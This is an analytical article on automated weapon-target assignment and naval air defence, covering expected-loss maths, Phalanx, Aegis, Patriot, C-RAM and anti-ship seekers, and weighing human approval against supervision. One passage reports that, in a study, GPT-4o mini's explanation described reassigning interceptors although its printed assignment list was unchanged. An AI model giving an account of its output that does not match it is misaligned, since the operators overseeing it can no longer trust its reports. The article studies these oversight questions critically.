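Suppose the frigate has three interceptors ready, each with a 0.7 probability of stopping a missile. One missile is heading for the frigate, which the navy values at 10, and another for a merchant ship, which it values at 6. Firing two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. Firing one at the first and two at the second leaves 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 3.54. Now suppose the merchant ship is a ferry with a thousand people aboard, and the navy values it at 20.

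| Interceptors on the frigate's missile / the other missile | Expected loss, merchant ship at 6 | Expected loss, merchant ship at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 6.27 | 20.27 |
| 2 / 1 | **2.70** | 6.90 |
| 1 / 2 | 3.54 | **4.80** |
| 0 / 3 | 10.16 | 10.54 |

The best assignment flips, although nothing about the missiles or the interceptors has changed.

When the interceptors are identical, software can find the best assignment by placing them one at a time, each where it reduces expected loss the most. With the merchant ship at 6, the first interceptor goes to the threat to the frigate and reduces expected loss by 7. The second goes to the threat to the merchant ship and reduces it by 4.2, and the third goes to the threat to the frigate and reduces it by another 2.1.

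Assigning weapons is harder when they differ. Suppose the frigate has one interceptor that stops either missile 80% of the time, and a gun that stops the missile aimed at the frigate 70% of the time but the other only 10% of the time. A system that works down the ranking and gives each threat the best remaining weapon will use the interceptor on the frigate's missile, for an expected loss of 7.4. Using the gun there and the interceptor on the other missile reduces the expected loss to 4.2. Software can compare every combination for two threats, but twenty different interceptors and ten threats allow 10^20 assignments. No known method solves the general problem quickly in every case, although good approximations exist. Norkin, for example, rewrites it in a form that standard optimisation software can handle.

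These calculations assume that the ship fires all its interceptors at once. If there is time, it can fire one at each missile, check the result and save the third for a missile that survives. In the original example, this reduces the expected loss from 2.7 to about 1.8, and the third interceptor is not needed 49% of the time.

### Who sets the values

The officer in the operations room rarely has time to decide how much a ferry is worth relative to a frigate. Staff may have set those values before the convoy left port, either by ranking the ships or by accepting the manufacturer's default settings. The officer then approves a weapon assignment that depends on values someone else chose.

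In practice, a system also has to multiply V by the probability that the threat is heading for that ship. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the second missile is aimed at the ferry, and it otherwise threatens nothing, its value falls from 20 to 5, and the frigate gets the second interceptor again. The allocation of interceptors therefore depends on guesses about intent as well as judgements about value.

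Choosing what to minimise is a value judgement too. If the navy wants the best chance of stopping both missiles, the 2/1 and 1/2 assignments are equally good, each with a 63.7% chance, whatever the ships are worth. Norkin also describes setting a minimum chance of success for particular threats. A rule requiring at least a 90% chance of intercepting any missile aimed at the ferry would assign two interceptors to that missile even if the ferry's V were low.

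A learned model that replaces the formula still depends on these judgements. If it learns by reward, its designers set the reward for saving each ship. If it learns from officers' past choices, it will tend to reproduce their priorities, and there may be no number that anyone can look up and dispute.

### Learning in simulation

A learned method for assigning weapons to threats is worth having only if it beats some very simple rules. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who fires a fixed number of shots in each round, sees which threats survive and fires again. It considers three aims: clearing the attack as fast as possible, maximising the chance of clearing it by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible before the deadline.

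Spreading shots evenly over the surviving threats, regardless of how hard each is to hit, is optimal for all three aims when the threats are equally hard to hit or the defender has only two shots per round. When the number of shots grows as fast as the number of threats, the even spread takes on average at most a fixed number of rounds more than the best possible policy. In numerical tests, simple rules that accounted for difficulty came close to the optimum.

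This work is mathematical and computational, with no ship involved, but it suggests that machine learning has more to offer in estimating p and intent than in the assignment itself. None of the three aims includes a V, so a missile heading for the ferry counts the same as one heading for an empty barge. Few navies would deliberately value the two equally.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) used a large language model to assign interceptors to incoming targets. The two-dimensional simulation at the German Aerospace Center had ten interceptors, ten targets that did not manoeuvre, and three sites to protect. At intervals, the program sent GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels and site priorities. The model returned a list of assignments in one to two seconds. The interceptors stopped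 all ten targets.

The test suggests that a language model can do the job in an easy case, but it gives no reason to prefer one, because classical algorithms performed about as well in the same scenario. The model's result may also owe something to the first assignment, which came from either a classical algorithm or a random draw. The model was instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so if a classical algorithm supplied the first one, a model that merely copied its input would have done well.

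Autenrieb and Ostermann see an advantage in not having to set weights for distance, speed and priority. People still supplied the threat levels and priorities, and the instructions still told the model to favour important sites, but nobody explicitly specified how much each factor should count against the others. The model's explanations may not reveal this either. In the paper's example response, the accompanying text describes reassigning two interceptors, although the printed list is identical to the previous one.

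### Startle and Sycoiea at sea

The Royal Navy tested this kind of software against live missiles in 2021, on the frigate HMS Lancaster and the destroyer HMS Dragon. The tests took place during Formidable Shield, a three-week NATO exercise off Scotland and Norway. According to the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021), a program called Startle monitored the air picture and gave the crew alerts and recommendations. A second program, Sycoiea, built on Startle by evaluating threats and advising on the best weapon. Scott (2021) reported in Janes that Sycoiea covers both a single ship and a group, so it addresses the convoy problem as well as self-defence.

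According to the UK government's press release, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*, Roke developed Startle, CGI developed Sycoiea, and BAE Systems helped make both work alongside the ships' existing radar and combat systems. The release calls the trial an "operational experiment". A sailor on HMS Lancaster said he had identified missile threats more quickly than usual and could "even outwit the operations room".

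That evidence is encouraging but thin. Neither official statement gives an error rate, the number of attacks or a comparison with a crew working without the software. The Royal Navy described the programs as AI and machine learning applications but did not say which parts were learned. Exercise ranges are also normally clear of airliners, and everyone aboard knows that missiles are coming, so the trial was probably a much harder test of speed than of judgement.

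Neither the Royal Navy nor the makers appear to have announced since then that Startle or Sycoiea has entered service. Roke's *What is STARTLE®?* still refers to successful sea trials. In January 2025 the government announced RECODE, an upgrade to the combat management systems on Royal Navy ships. ASDNews' *Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded* (2025) lists threat evaluation and weapon assignment among the tools those systems already provide, so the function is in service even though Startle and Sycoiea have only been trialled.

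In a later parliamentary answer on AI decision support, reported in UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*, a minister named underwater detection and maritime situational awareness as the Royal Navy's work. The minister did not include air defence among the naval items, but a short parliamentary answer may not list everything.

### Wargames on land

The US Air Force has published more figures, from a series of wargames in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second wargame, in 2025, tested the choice of the best available weapon for a target, which BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* calls "match effectors".

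The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, with comparable accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the press release's enthusiasm with a conference speaker's more measured assessment.

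Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be bad, and an officer would need 50 minutes to read all 300 at ten seconds each. The extra options help only if the software also ranks them well, so the ranking needs to be tested.

In the third event, seven teams built tools that generated whole plans of action for American, Canadian and British operators. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) also reported that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the people did.

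This compares the best machine with typical human performance, which favours the machines. Fewer than half of the trained operators' plans passed, which also raises the question of how the judges scored them. The problems included bomber routes, refuelling and moving aircraft between bases, which have little in common with stopping a missile 90 seconds away. The results therefore support using software to draft plans when there are minutes to spare, but are much weaker evidence for using it to choose an interceptor aboard a frigate.

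The Air Force followed with a larger experiment in May 2026. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, quotes the experiment's director as saying that early trends showed the same acceleration, though analysis was continuing. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a further two-week event that collected data on operators' workload. The organisers plan for tools that pass such tests to move to classified networks for operational use.

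### One answer, a list or a countdown

The officer's remaining decision depends heavily on how the software presents its result. If it recommends a single option, the officer can accept or refuse it. Refusing is harder, because the officer then has to come up with an alternative in the time left.

A ranked list shows the alternatives. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two of the DASH tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. Choosing from a list takes longer, though, and the scores can hide the most important judgement, which is how much each ship is worth. An officer who sees expected losses of 2.7 and 3.54 can tell that the first option is better, but not that the order would reverse if the merchant ship were worth more than the frigate. If the screen also showed the values of 10 for the frigate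 and 6 for the merchant ship, an officer who knew about the ferry could object.

A list can also show the trade-offs between options. Most assignment software optimises a single criterion, according to *A multiobjective approach towards weapon assignment in a ground-based air defence environment*. With two criteria, the frigate's screen might show two options, firing three interceptors for an expected loss of 2.7 or firing two for an expected loss of 4.8 with one left over. The better choice depends on whether another attack is coming, which the officer may know something about.

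In the third form, the default goes ahead unless someone stops it. The officer supervises rather than approves, deciding only whether to intervene, so an officer who is busy, confused or looking at another screen counts as having agreed. Automation bias can weaken the officer's check in all three forms, and a short countdown makes this worse.

*An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence research paper, envisages a different arrangement, in which the operator weighs the aid's options alongside their own ranking. The operator's ranking is an independent check only if they make it before seeing the aid's. A frigate's crew may not have time for that under attack, but a navy could do it routinely in exercises to find out how often the two rankings differ.

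### Wrong values, airliners and empty launchers

Wrong values are hard to notice because the software correctly solves the problem it is given and raises no alarm. It might assign two interceptors to protect the frigate and one to protect the ferry, and the only sign of trouble would be that someone who knows the convoy finds this odd. An assessor can check for this in advance by changing each value V in a simulated raid, noting where the recommendation changes, and asking who approved the current setting and when.

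The value of p can also be misleading, particularly because the formula assumes that interceptors fail independently. Suppose 20% of engagements fail for a reason that affects every interceptor, such as an error in the track. If each interceptor still succeeds 70% of the time overall, the chance that two both miss is 21%, not the 9% given by the formula. The second interceptor is then worth much less than the software calculates. In test firings, pairs of interceptors would miss together more often than expected from the single-shot record.

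The textbook formula doesn't count the harm of shooting down a civilian aircraft. Roux and van Vuuren define threats as aircraft that another system has classified as hostile, near hostile or unknown, so an unidentified airliner enters the ranking. Suppose an unknown track has a 10% chance of being a missile aimed at the frigate and a 90% chance of being an airliner. Multiplying the frigate's value of 10 by the 10% chance gives 1, and a spare interceptor reduces the expected loss by 0.7. The formula assigns the interceptor because doing so reduces the expected loss, however slightly.

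The same shot has a 63% chance of bringing down an airliner. Once the calculation includes that loss, firing is worthwhile only if the navy values the airliner and everyone aboard at less than about 1.1, or a ninth of the frigate's value. The textbook version in effect sets this value at zero. On the screen, the fault appears as an unknown track that rises in the ranking as it follows an airway towards the ship. An assessor should insist on replaying recorded civilian traffic through the software, an inexpensive test, to check whether it ever matches any of that traffic with a weapon.

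A similar omission leads to empty launchers. The basic formula limits how many interceptors the ship can use but puts no value on keeping any, so it will use all of them on whatever threats are present. The model that Chen and colleagues studied also requires the defender to fire its full allotment in every round until the last threat is gone. Seapower's *Navy Seeks to Accelerate Adoption of AI/ML Powered Systems* cites reports that the US Navy used $1 million missiles against $100,000 Houthi drones in the Red Sea. The price comparison is a little misleading, since a drone can damage a ship worth far more than either weapon. The more serious problem is that the missile will not be available for the next attack.

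Norkin's version adds a cost for each weapon. In the example with the merchant ship at 6, the third interceptor removes only 2.1, so it is not fired if its cost is higher than that. A cost above 4.2 would leave the merchant ship undefended, so the cost needs as much scrutiny as V. An assessor can run the same raid with a full magazine and with a nearly empty one. If the software still recommends two interceptors per target when four are left and more attackers are likely, it is giving no weight to saving interceptors for later attackers.

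## Automatic firing in ship defences and missile interceptors

Many ships and air-defence batteries can fire an interceptor without waiting for a person once software has matched it to an incoming missile. Armed forces gave computers this authority long before machine learning was practical. According to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), American engineers built the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, and the operating principle has not changed since. The system measures an object's direction and speed and compares them with limits that people have set.

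SIPRI found automatic air defences in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the number at 30 or more because it counts only countries whose defences have a mode that fires unless a supervisor steps in.

### Phalanx

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles. The US Navy tested it in 1977 and, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea. It searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, and assesses kills, on its own. An older U.S. Department of Defense sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists "cease fire" as an automatic function.

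SIPRI describes three checks that the software makes before firing. The object must be getting closer, its predicted path must hit the ship, and its speed must lie between a lower and an upper limit, which people can adjust. Friend-or-foe equipment is uncommon on guns of this kind, so the target profile is based on how the object moves and contains very little information about what it is.

Suppose the crew sets the speed limits at 150 and 1,000 metres a second (invented figures). A helicopter approaching at 70 metres a second falls outside this range, but an anti-ship missile at 300 and a friendly jet flying straight at the ship at 200 both fall within it. To protect the jet, the crew has to keep it off that course or take the gun out of automatic mode.

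An operator can abort an engagement, and if the controls fail, people on board can physically disable the gun. CNAS considers this an important safeguard, along with the wired connection between operator and weapon. The magazine also limits the damage, since it holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of fire at 4,500 rounds a minute. However, if an operator takes two seconds to stop a mistaken burst, the gun will already have fired 150 rounds.

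SIPRI only assumes that crews normally supervise such guns rather than approve each engagement. The assumption is reasonable for a last line of defence, but the rules of engagement are not public. In the current version, crews can also work more slowly, using control stations to see and identify a target before engaging it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX. This option probably matters most against helicopters and small boats, which are slower than missiles and easier to confuse with harmless traffic.

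The Navy calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon that can do all this by itself. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), a supplier's brochure, makes the same claim in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support. The claim is also doubtful because Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, quote Thales as saying that its Goalkeeper gun automatically performs the entire process from surveillance to destruction.

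### Aegis

Phalanx defends one ship at very short range, while Aegis controls missiles that can reach far beyond the horizon. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a design that runs "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 objects. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says the automation minimises dependence on operators. How much the system does without them depends on the crew's instructions.

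Crews instruct Aegis through "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules. The condition can refer to a track's position, height, course, speed, identity and reply to the friend-or-foe challenge. The action can go as far as launching an interceptor. Before a deployment, the crew writes general statements and others for the threats it expects in the region, and it should revise them when the ship moves to a new region.

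Each statement is easy to read, but a set of them is harder to check. One might label any aircraft hostile if it flies faster than 250 metres a second and does not answer the challenge, and another might set the system to engage hostile tracks within 20 kilometres. Neither looks reckless, but with both active the system could shoot down a neutral jet with a broken transponder. The officer who wrote the second statement may never have read the first.

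With the right statements active, Aegis can go from detection to launch without further input. In ordinary service, the US Navy chooses to have a person decide whether to launch. The commanding officer holds the authority to fire, and a keyed fire inhibit switch disables the launchers whatever the software recommends. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, but its source is a 2005 conference paper about simulation models, which is weak evidence of what crews do now.

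Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, puts less weight on operator approval. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat*, the company's Rich Calabrese said Aegis could in theory operate fully autonomously, and that whether it does depends on how much crews trust it. He also said that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop", and described "command by negation", in which the operator supervises the system rather than approving its actions. Calabrese was speaking for a company that sells the automation, so his remarks are better evidence of what the system can do than of how the Navy uses it.

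Like Aegis, the Ship Self-Defense System offers both arrangements. A training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes how it combines a ship's separate radars into one picture. The system either shows operators a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the attacker, launches decoys or does several of these at once.

### Patriot

A Patriot battery fires by itself only when it is in auto-fire mode and its status is set to ready. It then engages whatever the software classifies as an active threat. In semi-automatic mode, a ready battery needs approval before it fires. A battery on standby does not fire in either mode.

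In auto-fire mode, moving a battery from standby to ready amounts to an order to fire, as CNAS points out, but the operator may think of it as preparation. This confusion seems to have contributed to one of the 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft. It is easy to reproduce on a simulator by asking operators what will happen when they press the button.

People set the criteria beforehand for classing an object as a threat, mainly its speed, its height and, for aircraft, its transponder signal. Commanders also set a weapons control status. Under "weapons hold", a unit fires only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at objects identified as hostile, so an unidentified airliner is fairly safe. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not identified as friendly, which puts that airliner in real danger.

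The operator stops the battery from firing by withholding approval in semi-automatic mode or by returning the battery to standby in auto-fire mode. SIPRI says the choice of mode depends on the threat, how imminent it is, and the circumstances. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, uses the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that move back and forth between such modes.

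### Iron Dome and the gun on land

The software in Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, predicts where a rocket will land and uses that prediction to assess whether it is worth intercepting. A rocket heading for an empty field can be left to fall.

Someone has to decide beforehand which places the interceptors will defend. If families have pitched tents in a field that the map still marks as empty, the system will let a rocket land among them even though its software is working correctly. An assessor therefore needs to know who updates the map and how often, as well as how the system identifies objects.

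SIPRI says that for Iron Dome, as for Patriot, whether operators approve launches or only supervise them depends on the threat and the circumstances, but public information on the rules is too scarce for a detailed comparison. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting, one speaker put Iron Dome's success rate at almost 90% and added that it had at times misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats. The success rate does not measure these misidentifications, since it counts only targets the system tried to hit.

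The US Army uses the Phalanx gun on land, in a system called C-RAM, to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Aircraft constantly take off and land at these bases. The computer receives updates on civilian and friendly flights, works out the zones in which it may fire, and blocks out a sector around each friendly aircraft. An operator must then confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar bomb and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. CNAS quotes an operator who described this step as pressing a button that authorises the gun to track and destroy the projectile.

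So the same gun can fire under supervision on a ship and only with approval on a base.

### What machine learning adds to these systems

Public sources contain little evidence of learned components in Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot or Iron Dome. The Navy, General Dynamics and RTX describe what Phalanx does without mentioning machine learning. For Aegis, the manufacturer claims there are learned "weights" in the radar, but crews write the rules that set the conditions for firing. SIPRI and CNAS mention no learned component in Patriot or Iron Dome, although their accounts are several years old.

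| System | Learned component in the decision to fire | What triggers automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Not documented | Closing, on course to hit, within speed limits |
| Aegis | Not documented; claimed for the radar only | The crew's doctrine statements |
| Patriot | Not documented | Classed as a threat while at ready in auto-fire mode |
| Iron Dome | Not documented | Predicted to land in a defended place |

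Air defences may use AI even where none is documented. Watts and Bode warn that many of these systems' capabilities are secret, and that published material on their autonomy is vague and sometimes contradictory because the subject is politically sensitive. They also record that an upgrade to Goalkeeper brought "new algorithms". That could mean a neural network or a better way of predicting where to aim, and a buyer would have to ask which.

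A long record with rule-based firing is weak evidence that a learned replacement would be reliable. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) observes that, landmines aside, autonomous targeting began with objects at sea and in the air, where the surroundings are generally less complex. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of situations than the older, more bounded systems faced. Both organisations campaign for restrictions, but the point doesn't depend on their politics. A classifier that picks out trucks in a town would need its own record, because forty years of Phalanx only show how three simple checks perform on fast objects over open water.

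### How many seconds are left

The case for automatic firing depends on how much time a crew has, which is easy to estimate. A radar cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, this comes to 27.6 kilometres.

Suppose the frigate's crew wants to stop the missile 10 kilometres out. At 300 metres a second, the missile takes 59 seconds to cover the 17.6 kilometres to that point. The radar and software need 10 of those seconds to form a firm track, and the interceptor needs 11 to fly to the meeting point. That leaves about 38 seconds for a decision.

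A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers the same distance in under 20 seconds, but tracking and the interceptor's flight take 21. Even if the frigate fired the instant it had a track, its interceptor would reach the meeting point too late. This leaves no time for a decision, so anyone who authorises the frigate to fire must do so before the missile appears.

The answer also depends on things the navy can change. The table assumes that the interceptor averages the same speed in every case. This makes the 5-kilometre row look slightly better than it should, because a real interceptor spends its first seconds accelerating.

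| Arrangement | Time to decide, missile at 300 m/s | Time to decide, missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Radar at 20 m, meeting point 10 km out | 38 s | None |
| Radar at 30 m, meeting point 10 km out | 52 s | 3 s |
| Radar at 20 m, meeting point 5 km out | 60 s | 10 s |
| Airborne radar at 1,000 m, meeting point 10 km out | 411 s | 123 s |

Raising the ship's radar by 10 metres hardly helps against the fast missile. Letting the missile come closer gains ten seconds but uses up most of the room for a second shot. An airborne radar helps far more than either, provided an aircraft is in the air, it can send the ship a good enough track, and the interceptor can use that track.

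These are seconds for the whole crew to detect a problem, discuss it and act. They aren't seconds of calm attention from one officer.

### Does speed require automatic firing?

The usual argument for automatic firing is that a missile may arrive before a person can decide, so the defence must be able to fire by itself. CNAS considers supervised automatic defences clearly valuable for this reason, and US policy exempts some of them from the senior approval that other autonomous weapons need.

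The argument holds for the fast missile in the first row of the table. It also holds for a saturation attack, in which many slower missiles arrive together. If eight missiles appear at once at 300 metres a second, an officer has 38 seconds to approve eight shots, or less than five seconds for each. The officer could approve all eight with one button, which takes no longer than approving one. But that means accepting the software's label for all eight tracks, which is close to switching the system to automatic.

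Vehicle protection systems, which shoot down anti-tank rockets just before they hit, are an even clearer case. SIPRI cites one with a reaction time of under a millisecond and says these systems leave no time for a person to authorise or even supervise a shot. A person with too little time can also make things worse. CNAS gives the example of chess teams that pair a person with a computer. With only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. Chess is only loosely comparable to an air attack, but time pressure plausibly makes human input less useful in both.

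Even where the argument works, a person still needs to decide, but must do so before the missile appears. A captain who turns on automatic firing before entering a dangerous strait may have had hours to think about the zones, the speed limits and the airliners sharing the airspace. The fact that a system can only work automatically also doesn't mean a navy or army should field it. SIPRI reported in 2017 that the United States had pioneered vehicle protection but had never fielded it, partly out of concern for civilians and friendly troops nearby.

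The argument that crews have too little time to decide fails when they have more warning. A drone flying at 50 metres a second at the same height as the missile would give the frigate's crew more than five minutes. The drone's speed therefore doesn't justify using automatic mode, though saving the crew effort may be a good reason to use it in a long battle.

The case for automatic firing is much weaker in crowded airspace. A short warning makes waiting more dangerous, but it doesn't make a wrong shot any less harmful, and more traffic means more chances of one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over an area with 60 Patriot batteries. A Pentagon task force cited by CNAS estimated that possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If there were two million encounters, and the software made a dangerous mistake in one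 per million, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 86%.

C-RAM is the best counterexample to the claim that fast weapons leave no time for human approval. A mortar bomb fired from two kilometres away is in the air for roughly 20 seconds, less time than the frigate has against its slower missile, yet a person approves the shot. This is possible because the computer has already done everything else, and the operator only has to judge whether the object is a rocket or mortar bomb and whether a friendly aircraft is in the way. The operator may not check much in those few seconds, and CNAS itself warns that without the right training and culture, such an operator is in the loop in name only. Still, whether a weapon is too fast for human approval depends on what the person has to judge as well as on the weapon's speed.

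### Ways to limit automatic fire

If some automatic firing is necessary, a navy can still limit when it happens, most obviously by narrowing the zone where it is allowed. A rule that allows automatic fire only at inbound objects below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres a second would exclude airliners almost completely, because they are slow when they fly low. But firing at any threat outside those limits would have to wait for approval.

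A second limit is how long the system stays on automatic. At the ICRC's meeting, someone asked whether systems like C-RAM worked too fast for a person to intervene. The speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. That doesn't answer the question, because limiting those periods gives an operator no more time to stop a particular shot. But it does reduce the number of innocent aircraft the system can encounter. If traffic is even through the day, a system on automatic for 20 minutes a day encounters one seventy-second of the aircraft it would if it were always on automatic.

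The speaker also said that C-RAM had caused no reported harm to bystanders in 11 years. This record is encouraging, but C-RAM achieved it with limited hours, blocked sectors, self-destructing shells and operators who approve shots, so it does not show that the gun would be safe if any one of these safeguards were removed.

A crew can also automate its less harmful responses first. If the Ship Self-Defense System responds to a false target, launching decoys wastes them, but firing a missile could endanger nearby aircraft. A ship could therefore release decoys and jam automatically, but require human approval for missiles unless the warning is too short for someone to give it.

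*Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, would make this kind of judgement part of doctrine. It proposes that the weapons control status a commander may set for an autonomous weapon should depend on how hard it is to tell targets from other objects in that place. The most permissive status would be available only where this is simple. The rule seems sensible for a frigate, which may spend the morning in open ocean and the afternoon under an airway. Its weakness is that it relies on someone to decide that a place is simple and to revise that decision when the traffic changes.

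Human supervision limits these systems much less than the term suggests. Watts and Bode list reaction times of about six seconds for Goalkeeper and for Crotale, a French missile system that also has a naval version. If the system launches six seconds after detection, the supervisor has six seconds to notice the track, doubt it and press a button. Watts and Bode describe Crotale's operator as having a "time-restricted veto". But the passage they quote as evidence says only that the operator may override the sensor the software has selected, which is not the same as stopping the shot, so buyers should ask for a demonstration of the veto.

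Realistically, a supervisor can stop a run of mistakes only after the first one. If a launcher fires every three seconds and the officer needs 15 seconds to understand that something is wrong, it will have fired about five interceptors by then. If each shot needed approval, the same officer could stop after one. CNAS compares the person to a circuit breaker for this reason. It also worries that many copies of a system could fail in the same way at the same time, which people rarely do. The same concern applies to a navy that loads the same settings on every ship.

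### After launch

Whether anyone can stop an interceptor after launch depends on how it finds its target. In its last phase, the Standard Missile-2, a long-serving American naval interceptor, homes on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target using a separate radar called an illuminator. If the crew turns the illuminator away, the missile has nothing to home on, so in principle they can still make it miss.

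Newer interceptors such as the SM-6 carry their own radar and can complete an interception without an illuminator. The War Zone reports that a destroyer has three illuminators and a cruiser four, which limits how many missiles they can guide at once, and that missiles that guide themselves avoid this limit. However, the crew can no longer call off a shot by switching off the illuminator, which was the simplest way to do it. A radio link could serve the same purpose if the missile accepts an order to turn away or destroy itself, but a buyer has to ask about that for each missile, since "fire and forget" describes only the guidance.

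Any abort has to happen fast. In the frigate example, the interceptor flies for 11 seconds, so an officer who learns after five seconds that the target is an airliner has six left to pass the order and have it take effect. Gun shells cannot be recalled, and self-destruction only reduces the danger from shells that miss.

The crew approves a track on a screen, but a missile with its own seeker makes the final identification when it searches an area of sky and selects an object there. This is usually the object the crew was tracking. But if the track was false or another aircraft is close by, the missile may select something the crew never considered, even if they checked the track carefully. CNAS mentions this as a possible explanation for one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

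## Anti-ship missiles that look for their target after launch

An anti-ship missile can fly for ten or twenty minutes towards a ship that keeps moving. By the time its seeker switches on, the crew's information is old, and the missile has to find the ship again among other vessels nearby. An interceptor is in the air for only seconds, so its seeker usually finds the object that the crew was tracking.

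Suppose the frigate is now the attacker, and a patrol aircraft has identified an enemy warship 200 kilometres away. Before launch, the crew decides which ship to attack, where that ship will probably be, what route the missile will fly and where it may search. They also load a description of the ship into newer missiles. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy F-35C completes first LRASM flight tests for long-range anti-ship strike* gives a similar list for the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), an American weapon launched from aircraft, and includes clearance under the rules of engagement.

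After launch, the missile navigates to a set point without choosing a target. Its seeker then switches on, and software searches the area, compares what it finds with the target profile, and selects one object or none. Some missiles check the object again on the final approach. Although the crew had positively identified a warship when they fired, the missile may hit a different ship.

### Seekers that take what they find

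Older anti-ship missiles carry a small radar and little information about the target. The crew sets where the radar switches on and how much sea it covers. The missile then homes on an echo strong enough to come from a ship, typically the first or the strongest. Echo strength doesn't reliably show what kind of ship it is, because it varies with the angle of the hull, and a big freighter can return more energy than a destroyer.

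The British container ship Atlantic Conveyor is the best-known loss to such a missile. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine Super Étendard jets fired Exocet missiles at the British task group. According to a participant's account hosted by the Old Cranwellians, commanders feared this combination of aircraft and missile more than any other threat to their carriers. The Exocets hit Atlantic Conveyor instead, killing twelve of her crew. Ten helicopters were also lost, so troops who were meant to fly across the islands had to walk.

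According to a reconstruction on *Atlantic Conveyor*, a private research site, the missiles flew past decoys that the frigate Ambuscade had released, searched again and found the container ship Atlantic Conveyor rather than the carrier Hermes. The container ship was supposed to turn her stern towards them to present the smallest possible echo, but she turned the wrong way.

This is plausible, but it is an inference, not an official finding. The official papers are hard to consult. According to The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict*, visitors to Kew can read the Board of Inquiry's submission, but it is not online, and at least one file of witness statements is still closed. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* lists an eight-page letter about the attack, sent by the Ministry of Defence to the prime minister's office and declassified in 2012. Nobody seriously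 disputes that Exocets sank the ship, but it is less certain which ship the pilots thought they were attacking and how much the decoys affected the result.

The Exocets that hit the Atlantic Conveyor may have been working correctly, since they found a large ship in the area their radars covered. She was part of the military operation, because Britain's Ministry of Defence had requisitioned her to carry Harriers and helicopters, as Think Defence describes. But a hospital ship of the same size in the same place could have produced much the same radar echo.

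The second case is a peacetime accident. During an exercise in the Gulf of Oman on 10 May 2020, the Iranian frigate Jamaran fired a missile at a practice target that the support ship Konarak had released, and hit the Konarak instead. The army said 19 people were killed and 15 injured (CBS News, 2020). *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (Dahlgren, 2020) identifies the missile as a Noor, Iran's version of the Chinese C-802.

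Dawn's *19 die as Iran warship hit by 'friendly fire' in Gulf waters* quotes state television's explanation that the Konarak had moved the target into place and not left enough distance. That is probably true, but it leaves open the main question of whether a person or the missile's seeker picked the wrong ship, since the Konarak would have been too close in both cases. An officer on the Jamaran may have assigned the missile to the wrong radar contact, or may have assigned it correctly before the seeker switched to the bigger echo.

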